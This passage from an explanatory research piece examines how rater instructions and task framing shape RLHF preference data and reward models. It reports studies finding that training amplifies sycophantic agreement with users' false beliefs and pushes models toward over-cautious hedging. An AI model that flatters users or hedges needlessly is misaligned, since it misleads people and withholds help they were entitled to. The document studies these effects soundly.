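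$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the learned reward, $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by a small $\tau$ magnifies differences in reward. With $\tau = 0.1$, a reward bonus of 0.5 for cautious wording multiplies its odds by $e^{5}$, or about 148. If 10% of the starting model's answers were cautious, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 16.5:1, so about 94% of the new model's answers are cautious.

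The table shows the share of cautious answers after training for other bonuses and penalties, again starting from 10%:

| Learned bonus | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 11% | 12% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 15% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 23% | 94% |

These numbers are illustrative, and several things could make the real effect smaller. The reward model may learn only part of the bonus, or the company may stop training early. If cautious answers have other faults that lower their scores by 0.5, the bonus only offsets that loss. A very rare feature can also stay rare. If one answer in 100,000 had it at first, multiplying the odds by 148 brings it to about one in 700.

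Some companies skip the reward model and train directly on raters' choices, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO). As Liu and colleagues explain, DPO combines the Bradley-Terry formula with the formula for the ideal trained model, so a bonus in the choices affects DPO the same way it affects a reward model.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the same process for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They prove that light training makes such answers more common if they earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. With harder training, a few very high-scoring answers can matter more than the average. Suppose every plain answer scores 0, while 90% of cautious answers score −0.5 and the other 10% score 1. With a penalty of 1, training reduces the share of cautious answers from 10% to about 8%. With a penalty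 of 0.1, training raises it to over 99%. A company that knows only the average bonus therefore can't always predict whether training will make cautious answers more or less common.

They also tested the idea on public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of answers, the selected one agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

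This is good evidence that selecting for reward strengthens whatever preference the reward model already has, but it doesn't show that the raters' instructions created that preference. The reward models also favoured the correction for most questions.

Ordinary training data favor some features of answers about as strongly as the made-up bonus of 0.5 does. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used collection. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.64. Some of this preference is probably deserved, since lists can make an answer easier to use.

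The researchers then made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, structure or jargon. Across five features, human raters tended slightly to reject the answer with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model tended to score it higher (+0.36). Reward models can apparently rely on such features more than people do, even before anyone trains a language model on their scores.

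### Why the data can't separate values from framing

If all of a company's raters read the same instructions, their choices can't show how much of a 0.5 bonus for cautious wording came from those instructions. The raters may value caution at 0.5 and have ignored the instructions. They may be indifferent to caution, with the instructions adding the whole 0.5, or even dislike it by 0.5, with the instructions adding a full point. All three cases would produce a 62–38 split, so neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model can distinguish them.

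More elaborate statistical models don't solve this by themselves. A model can give each rater a separate reliability or taste, but that captures only how raters differ from one another, and a sentence they all read can shift all their judgments together. Ghafouri and colleagues make the related point that models that treat inconsistent choices as random variation around a preference don't distinguish a weak preference from a response to surface wording.

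The data need to include more than one description. If a company randomly assigns raters to two descriptions, gives both groups the same pairs and records which description each rater read, it can measure how the descriptions' effects differ. Suppose 62% of raters choose the cautious answer under one description and 50% under the other. The first description then adds about 0.5 more to the log-odds of choosing the cautious answer than the second does.

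Even this doesn't show what raters think of caution independent of any description. The first description may add 0.5 and the second nothing, or the second may subtract 0.5 and the first nothing. Asking only "Which is better?" doesn't provide a neutral baseline either, because raters have to supply the purpose themselves. The company still has to decide which description matches the question it wants raters to answer.

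Changes made in the normal course of business are harder to interpret. If a company rewrites its instructions in March, it can compare raters' choices from February and April, but it may also have changed its model or data vendor in March. And if every cautious answer is also long, the company can't tell whether the new instructions made raters prefer caution or length.

Most preference datasets have little of this variation. Ghafouri and colleagues had to look for datasets in which the same person had rated the same or similar items more than once. One of them, PluriHarms, has people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. In 16.7% of cases where the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. This doesn't measure the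 effect of instructions, because the wording changed in the prompt and not in the task, but nobody could have seen the inconsistency without the second wording.

### The same tweets under five layouts

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues directly tested whether task design affects the trained model. They had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, randomly assigning each person to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

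The researchers then used BERT, a language model, to train a separate set of classifiers on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. They tested the classifiers on the other 750 tweets, using labels from all five layouts. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a classifier's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it, so guessing would score 50%.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hate speech |
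|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

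People applied each label least often when both were on one screen, a layout the researchers suspect is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. They may have ticked one box and moved on. In the last two layouts, people applied whichever label came second to fewer tweets, perhaps because they were tired. The experiment didn't test either explanation for the lower counts.

The layout clearly changed the labels, but its effect on the classifiers is less clear. Their accuracy varied by no more than about 3 percentage points. A classifier that had mainly learned the habits its layout encouraged should have done best on test labels from that layout, but Kern and colleagues found no such advantage. Classifiers for offensive language tended to score lower on test labels from the one-screen layout, whichever labels they were trained on, so the layout used to collect test labels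 can change how good a model looks.

The classifiers also agreed with one another more than the people had. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the majority labels for hate speech from different layouts agreed at 0.48 to 0.60, while the classifiers' predictions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84. Training seems to have averaged out some of the disagreement, as we would expect if part of the disagreement was random.

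Two classifiers trained on different people's labels from the same layout would also have disagreed somewhat. The researchers would have needed such a pair to find out how much of the remaining disagreement came from the layout. The experiment shows that layout affects labels and suggests that some of the effect reaches the model, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

### Reward models trained on differently framed judgments

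*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closer to RLHF than earlier work. Researchers at Skywork AI had the same raters check comparisons in three ways, then trained a reward model on each set of judgments. In the first, raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also saw guidelines and notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, and what a good answer needed. In the third, they could also use search engines and other AI models. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks, and training on the three sets raised this to 71.4, 72.1 and 74.2, respectively.

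The notes and guidelines are the closest thing here to a change of framing, and they added 0.7 points. But each set used different comparisons, and reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the notes may have had very little effect. The larger gain from search engines probably came about because raters could check facts. Benchmarks with fixed answers also can't show whether a description changed how the reward model ranks equally correct answers.

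He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, wrote six versions of the scoring instructions and gave them to an AI judge rather than human raters. They used DPO to train a language model on the judge's scores from each version, keeping the prompts and the number of training pairs the same. The models' average scores on a group of benchmarks ranged from 40.3 to 43.5, compared with 34.0 before training.

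The simplest version, which asked the judge to score one answer at a time, did best. Showing the judge two answers at once lowered the average by 2 points. Adding general guidelines to that version changed the average by only 0.2, and replacing general guidelines with detailed ones for each task lowered it by 0.9. So instructions to a judge can change the model trained on its scores, at least when they change the format of the task. Human raters might react differently, since they can get tired or ignore a long list of criteria.

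Asking raters which response is better, rather than which is worse, might also affect what a reward model learns. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares how ten reward models score single tokens as answers to questions about the best and the worst thing ever. The scores for one question weren't simply the reverse of the scores for the other. The researchers suggest that asking raters only for the better response may make reward models more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative ones. They didn't collect judgments of which response was worse, so this is still a guess.

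Other experiments have trained systems on altered judgments, but those systems were not chatbots. For example, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned rewards from judgments in the driving game, Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers on feature labels, and Dandekar and colleagues trained grid-world agents on judgments from simulated raters.

No published study appears to have randomly assigned human raters to different descriptions of the same chatbot comparisons, trained a reward model on each group's choices, and trained a language model with each reward model. Such a study would need at least two groups with identical instructions to show how much the trained models differ by chance. It would also need to count features such as cautious wording in the models' answers, because two models can get the same benchmark score while one hedges nine times as often as the other.

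## Testing for these effects and reducing them

If a company suspects that a sentence in its instructions is changing raters' choices, it can test this by randomly assigning raters to two versions of the task description and giving both groups the same pairs of answers.

The company should decide beforehand what to count. If the sentence might make raters favour caution, someone can mark the more cautious answer in each pair, and the company can compare how often each group picks it. The overall total could stay the same, though, if the new wording made raters more cautious about medical questions and less cautious about coding. Counting the pairs where the two groups' majorities differ would reveal this. To measure how many majorities differ by chance, the test also needs a third group that reads the same description as the first.

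### How many raters a test needs

Suppose raters choose the cautious answer 50% of the time under the old description and 53% under the new one. If every judgment comes from a different person, the number of judgments needed for each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two percentages written as fractions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For $p_1 = 0.50$ and $p_2 = 0.53$, $n$ is about 4,350.

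Real raters make many judgments each, and one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. If each rater makes $m$ judgments with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the company has to multiply $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 50 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05, that is 3.45, so each version needs about 15,000 judgments from 300 raters. The table shows what happens with other workloads:

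| Judgments per rater | Raters per version | Judgments per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,350 | 4,350 |
| 10 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 50 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 200 | 240 | 48,000 |

Giving the same raters more work soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.05, the test needs at least about 220 raters per version, however much each of them does. A test that split OpenAI's 40 contractors into two groups of 20 couldn't have reliably detected a change smaller than about 10 percentage points. The 0.05 figure is an assumption, so a company should estimate its own correlation from a pilot.

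Small teams can have each rater work under both descriptions, which cancels out personal leanings. But the first description may still influence raters after they switch. Treiman and colleagues saw a similar lasting effect after participants stopped training an AI. Seeing both descriptions also makes it easy for raters to guess what the test is about.

The other way is to use only close comparisons. If a description moves close pairs from 50% to 65% but only one pair in five is close, the overall change is 3 points. A test on close pairs alone has to detect a 15-point change, which takes about 170 judgments per version, or about 575 after correcting for repeated judgments at 50 per rater. The company should pick the close pairs using other raters' earlier choices, and it can't assume that the result holds for easy pairs.

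By the same arithmetic, with nine people per question in the driving game and a correlation of 0.05, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could have reliably detected only differences of about 17 points or more. A real 10-point effect would have reached significance about 40% of the time, and the 10.4-point difference they found would not have been significant. The *Annotation Sensitivity* experiment, with about 180 people and 9,000 labels per layout, could have reliably detected a difference of about 4 points. The 7-point gap it found in offensive-language labels between the one-screen and two-screen layouts is well above that.

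### Checking raters against themselves

A cheaper check is to ask the same person the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats of this kind in existing data, and they sort people's responses into four types:

- **Non-attitudes.** The rater has no opinion but answers because the task requires it. In the PRISM dataset, one person saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
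- **Constructed preferences.** The rater forms a view on the spot. Someone gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.
- **Measurement artifacts.** The rating reflects a failure of the task. A chatbot repeated a user's message word for word, and one person gave this 91 and then 50.
- **Genuine preferences.** These should stay fairly stable, although a person who is still making up their mind may waver.

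The researchers propose a check for each kind of instability. Rating an identical item differently over time suggests non-attitudes, while rating equivalent wordings differently suggests constructed preferences. If a rater's choice changes when the two answers swap places, the rater may be taking shortcuts. Companies can also check whether a rater takes a coherent position across several items about the same value.

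In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These numbers depend heavily on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could have a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, as the definition nearly guarantees. Some exchanges came from longer conversations, so an earlier message might have changed what the rater thought of a reply.

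One wording check used *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people each rated the harm of 150 prompts, chosen to include many borderline cases. Two of the prompts ask how to reverse-engineer an app, one from a "security researcher" and the other from someone "studying penetration testing". About 22% of raters scored these two more than 30 points apart, but they disagreed about which was more harmful, so the average scores differed by only 1.1 points. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, about 24% gave scores that far apart, and the averages differed by 14.9 points. A reward model would be much more likely to learn the difference between the reactor prompts, because the opposing differences on the app prompts would average out with more raters.

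Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points, but their appendix suggests that the effects were smaller. They split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, and 13.2 points is the gap between the halves' average ratings. Keeping only the more consistent half would therefore move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

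For the verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters from each half and compared the majorities with those from the full pool. The verdict changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent raters and for 11 with the less consistent ones. The total, 28 of 150, almost exactly matches the published percentage, but removing inconsistent raters seems to account for only the 17, or about 11%. A random half of the raters would presumably have changed the verdict on some borderline prompts too.

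These raters may not have been inconsistent in the ordinary sense either. The researchers compared how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random selections of that person's ratings. But the requests in *PluriHarms* range from benign to plainly harmful, so someone who gives a mild privacy request 10 and a severe one 90 could look less consistent than someone who gives both 90, despite having read them more carefully. That might help explain why the "inconsistent" raters were also more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and filtering could simply make the model stricter.

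They also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of prompts that differed only in wording. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for one of the pairs. Yet only two participants (about 13%) changed any rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the other 13 people moved by 5 points on average, those two would each have had to move by about 100 points, the full length of the scale. The survey is also too small to settle much, and it mainly varied the prompts, not the instructions to raters.

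### What consistent answers can hide

If a company asks raters which answer is more helpful, and they all take "helpful" to mean "thorough", they will choose the longer answer whichever side of the screen it is on, and choose it again when they see the same pair days later. They will pass every consistency check, but the company will train a model that writes overly long answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that their checks can't detect a misreading of "helpful" that all raters share. They recommend comparing how different groups of people respond to the same items, and interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria. Group comparisons wouldn't reveal a shared misreading either, because they help only when some groups read the word differently. Interviews could reveal it, and so could a randomised test comparing the original wording with a version that defines "helpful" more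 fully.

Consistency checks also miss the effects of anything else that all the raters have read. If one sentence makes everyone favour caution by the same amount, it does so both times they judge an item, so their two judgments still agree. These checks are good at finding people who aren't really answering, but they can't replace comparing ratings collected under different task descriptions.

Checking the reward model's accuracy may not reveal bad labels either. ScienceToStartup summarises an experiment in which researchers deliberately corrupted training labels. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed the usual accuracy on pairs of answers. With half of the labels corrupted, choosing answers by reward was no better than choosing at random, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Corrupted labels are a cruder problem than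 a shift in framing, but a company that checks only this accuracy could miss both.

### Matching the remedy to the influence

No single remedy covers everything that a task description can change. Some of the measures below reduce an influence, and others only measure it:

| Influence | What the company can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about who wrote the text | Hide the author and the model's name | Raters guess from the style |
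| Beliefs about what the AI can do | Show representative successes and failures | Raters may not change their minds |
| Unknown beliefs about the AI or the purpose | Ask raters when they finish | Raters may not know what influenced them |
| The wording of the question | Assign several equivalent versions at random | The versions may not be equivalent |
| A wish to please the company | Use opposite hints to estimate its limits | Long-serving raters already know what the company likes |

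Hiding authorship is the easiest to justify, because raters rarely need to know the author to judge the text. The company can ask raters afterwards who they thought wrote each answer. Even if they guess no better than chance, wrong guesses can affect ratings, so the company should also check whether answers that raters attributed to an AI got lower scores. Lower scores would be hard to interpret, though, since a rater may guess "AI" because they disliked the answer.

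Questions about beliefs should also come at the end, because a rater who has just estimated how capable an AI is may keep thinking about it while rating. Specific questions are more useful than general ones. For example, if raters estimate that the AI would finish eight out of ten programming projects like the one they saw, the company can compare that with the number it actually finishes.

If raters' beliefs about the AI are badly wrong, examples of its work can correct them, provided the company picks the examples fairly. But even a fair sample can mislead raters. If an AI fails 20% of the time, about one in nine random samples of ten will contain no failures. The company should also tell raters the failure rate, then ask about their beliefs again to see whether those have changed.

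Varying the wording limits the effect of one badly chosen phrase. Suppose three versions add 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 to the score of a cautious answer. If equal numbers of raters see each version, the learned bonus will be about 0.2, compared with 0.5 if every rater saw the first version. Varying the wording won't reduce any bias that all the versions share.

The versions of a question also have to mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues count "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but not "accurate" and "accurate and complete", because the second adds a criterion. They also accept "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, which is doubtful because a racist joke could be harmful without being dangerous. If a company mixed those two questions, its average rating wouldn't be a clear measure of either quality.

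The bounding method doesn't reduce raters' wish to please. It also requires extra groups of raters, so it makes most sense for important decisions, such as whether to replace one model with another.

Repeated items cost less. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five people make 10,000 judgments in total at 50 cents each, and repeating 5% of them adds $250 to the $5,000 budget. The researchers estimate an overhead of 15% to 25% for adding wording variations and more than 50% for a full study with delayed repeats and interviews. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that gives only a rough idea of one person's reliability. A rater who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from under 60% to over 90%, so it would be unfair to dismiss someone on that basis alone.

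### How much to tell raters about the purpose

Some of these effects would shrink if raters knew less about the purpose of the task. Raters can't change their choices to teach an AI something if they don't know the choices will train it, or to produce the result a company hopes for if they don't know what that result is.

But raters have their own reasons to want to know what a task involves and what it is for. Someone might be willing to help improve a homework assistant but not a surveillance system. Someone asked to read violent or abusive text needs to know that before accepting the job. *Locating Risk* (2025), a study of the people who design such tasks, points out that standard approaches to documenting datasets describe how researchers collected the data but neglect disclosing risks to workers' well-being. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) proposes designs for warnings on annotation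 and moderation work, and finds that these involve trade-offs.

Hiding the task's purpose from raters may not improve the data much. Raters who get no explanation invent their own, which will vary from person to person, and many would correctly guess that they are training an AI. Telling respondents the hypothesis made little difference in Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, although paid raters have more at stake.

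A company can usually tell raters the purpose of their work while withholding the details that could bias their judgments. Raters should know what kind of system they are training, what their judgments are for, and what unpleasant material they may see. They don't need to know which answer came from the new model, which comparisons are test items, or which result the company hopes for. Similarly, patients in a blinded medical trial know what the trial is for but not which treatment they are getting.

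This also allows an honest test of whether the purpose matters. The company could tell everyone at sign-up that some of their work will train AI systems, then remind only one group of this beside each comparison. Since both groups would already know the purpose, the test would measure the effect of the reminder, which is probably smaller than the effect of learning the purpose for the first time. A test that kept one group uninformed would need a stronger justification, and the people in it should at least be able to withdraw their data afterwards.

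### Whether AI judges avoid the problem

The task description can still influence an AI judge, even though the judge doesn't get tired or worry about pay and the company can give it exactly the same instructions every time. AI judges are sensitive to a task's layout, and they also react to authorship labels, sometimes more strongly than people do.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from *Annotation Sensitivity* as offensive, hateful, both or neither. Each model did 12 versions of the task, three times each. The versions differed in whether the models labelled offensive language and hate speech separately or together, which of the two came first, whether tweets came one at a time or in batches of six, and whether the models also reported their confidence. The definitions of offensive language and hate speech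 were the same in every version.

When a model was run repeatedly on the same version, its labels agreed at a median kappa of 0.91, close to the maximum of 1. When the version changed, the median fell to 0.76. For the second comparison, the researchers used each model's most common label from the three runs, so random variation between runs explains little of the drop. A company that tested its AI judge only by rerunning it would therefore overestimate how dependable its labels are.

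The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the version of the task. Some of this variation came from the choice of model: GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. Seemingly minor choices also changed the labels. Showing tweets in batches lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points. Batching increased hate speech labels in three models and reduced them in four, so a correction that works for one model could make another's labels worse.

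Using more tweets wouldn't have solved this problem. With 3,000 tweets, the ordinary margin of error for the share that are offensive is about 1.5 percentage points either way. Reiter and colleagues estimate that this margin grows to 12.8 points after allowing for the choice of version and model.

They also compared the models with the people who had labelled the same tweets. Across the versions that didn't ask for confidence, the models' share of offensive labels had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with 3.3 points across the five human layouts. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. The models and people did not get the same set of versions, so this isn't good evidence that AI judges are more sensitive in general. Asking for both labels together reduced people's use of the offensive label by 6.0 points but increased the models' use of it by 2.7 points. Companies that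 test their instructions only on an AI, or only on people, therefore can't assume that the other will react in the same way.

The models' stated confidence didn't solve the problem either. It matched how often a model would repeat its own label much better than how often it would give the same label as a person, and all seven models reported lower confidence when the same tweets came in batches. If a company discards low-confidence labels, the task description could therefore affect which labels it keeps.

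Since the wording stayed the same, these results concern the structure of the task, not the judge's beliefs or the purpose it has in mind. The researchers did not train any models on the labels. Hate speech is also harder to define than many of the categories companies ask about. He and colleagues did train language models on an AI judge's scores and found that results differed between versions of the instructions, which suggests that some of this sensitivity can carry over to the trained models.

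One advantage of AI judges is that they are easier to test than human raters. A model can label the same tweet under 12 versions of the task without remembering the earlier ones, and Reiter and colleagues collected about 756,000 labels for each of the two categories this way. They recommend comparing at least two reasonable versions on the same items before trusting a result. Comparing two versions can reveal a problem, but measuring how large it is requires more versions.

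### What a dataset should publish

Outsiders can't run any of these tests on a company's raters, so they depend on what the company discloses. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examine OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They treat RLHF as partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a model may produce. They focus on how a company chooses its raters and what it tells them.

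D'Alonzo and colleagues compare current practice with the standards of survey research and find that it falls short in four areas. Companies don't establish that their questions measure what they are supposed to, or define whose opinions the raters represent. The researchers also fault how companies combine judgments and interpret the results. When they evaluate the practice as content moderation, they find that its rules are embedded so deeply in the trained model that outsiders have trouble examining them. They conclude that companies disclose too little for anyone to judge how well a released model serves people with different values.

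OpenAI has published some of this material. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024), a paper on RLHF, quotes from an OpenAI instruction sheet that asked labellers to mark requests for moral judgments or sexual content and to rank outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. But outsiders can't learn from one project's sheet what the raters for a later model read, or which sentences affected their choices.

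*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed standards for auditing and disclosure. But Lambert's textbook still describes collecting preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and notes that as of 2026 no open model has fully open human preference data.

For framing effects in particular, a useful dataset would include:

- the full text and layout of every version of the task, with dates, including what raters learned about the purpose, the AI and the authors
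- a record of which version each judgment came from, and an anonymous code for the rater who made it
- how the company recruited, paid, tested and corrected its raters, and why it removed anyone
- individual judgments, including ties, repeats and the order of the answers, not just majority verdicts
- for AI judges, the model version, the prompt, the settings and the date

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) presents a statistical framework for separating the sources of variation in labels. It recommends collecting repeated judgments and background information about raters, and having different raters judge overlapping sets of items. With few raters or little overlap, researchers can't tell whether unusual labels came from unusual items or unusual raters. Even with good records, several explanations can fit the same pattern of agreement between raters.

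Companies have some reasons not to publish their instructions or detailed background information about raters. The background information could identify individual raters, and the instructions would help competitors. The privacy problem is manageable because a study of framing mostly needs to know which judgments came from the same person, not who that person was. The competition problem is harder to solve, although a company could show its instructions to an outside auditor without publishing them.

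Kern and colleagues suggest that thin documentation may explain why researchers had trouble recreating CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the best-known image datasets. Poor records hurt companies too. If a company doesn't record at the time which version of the question each rater saw, it may never be able to work out whether ratings changed because raters changed their minds or because the question was different. Of everything on the list, this record is probably the easiest to keep.
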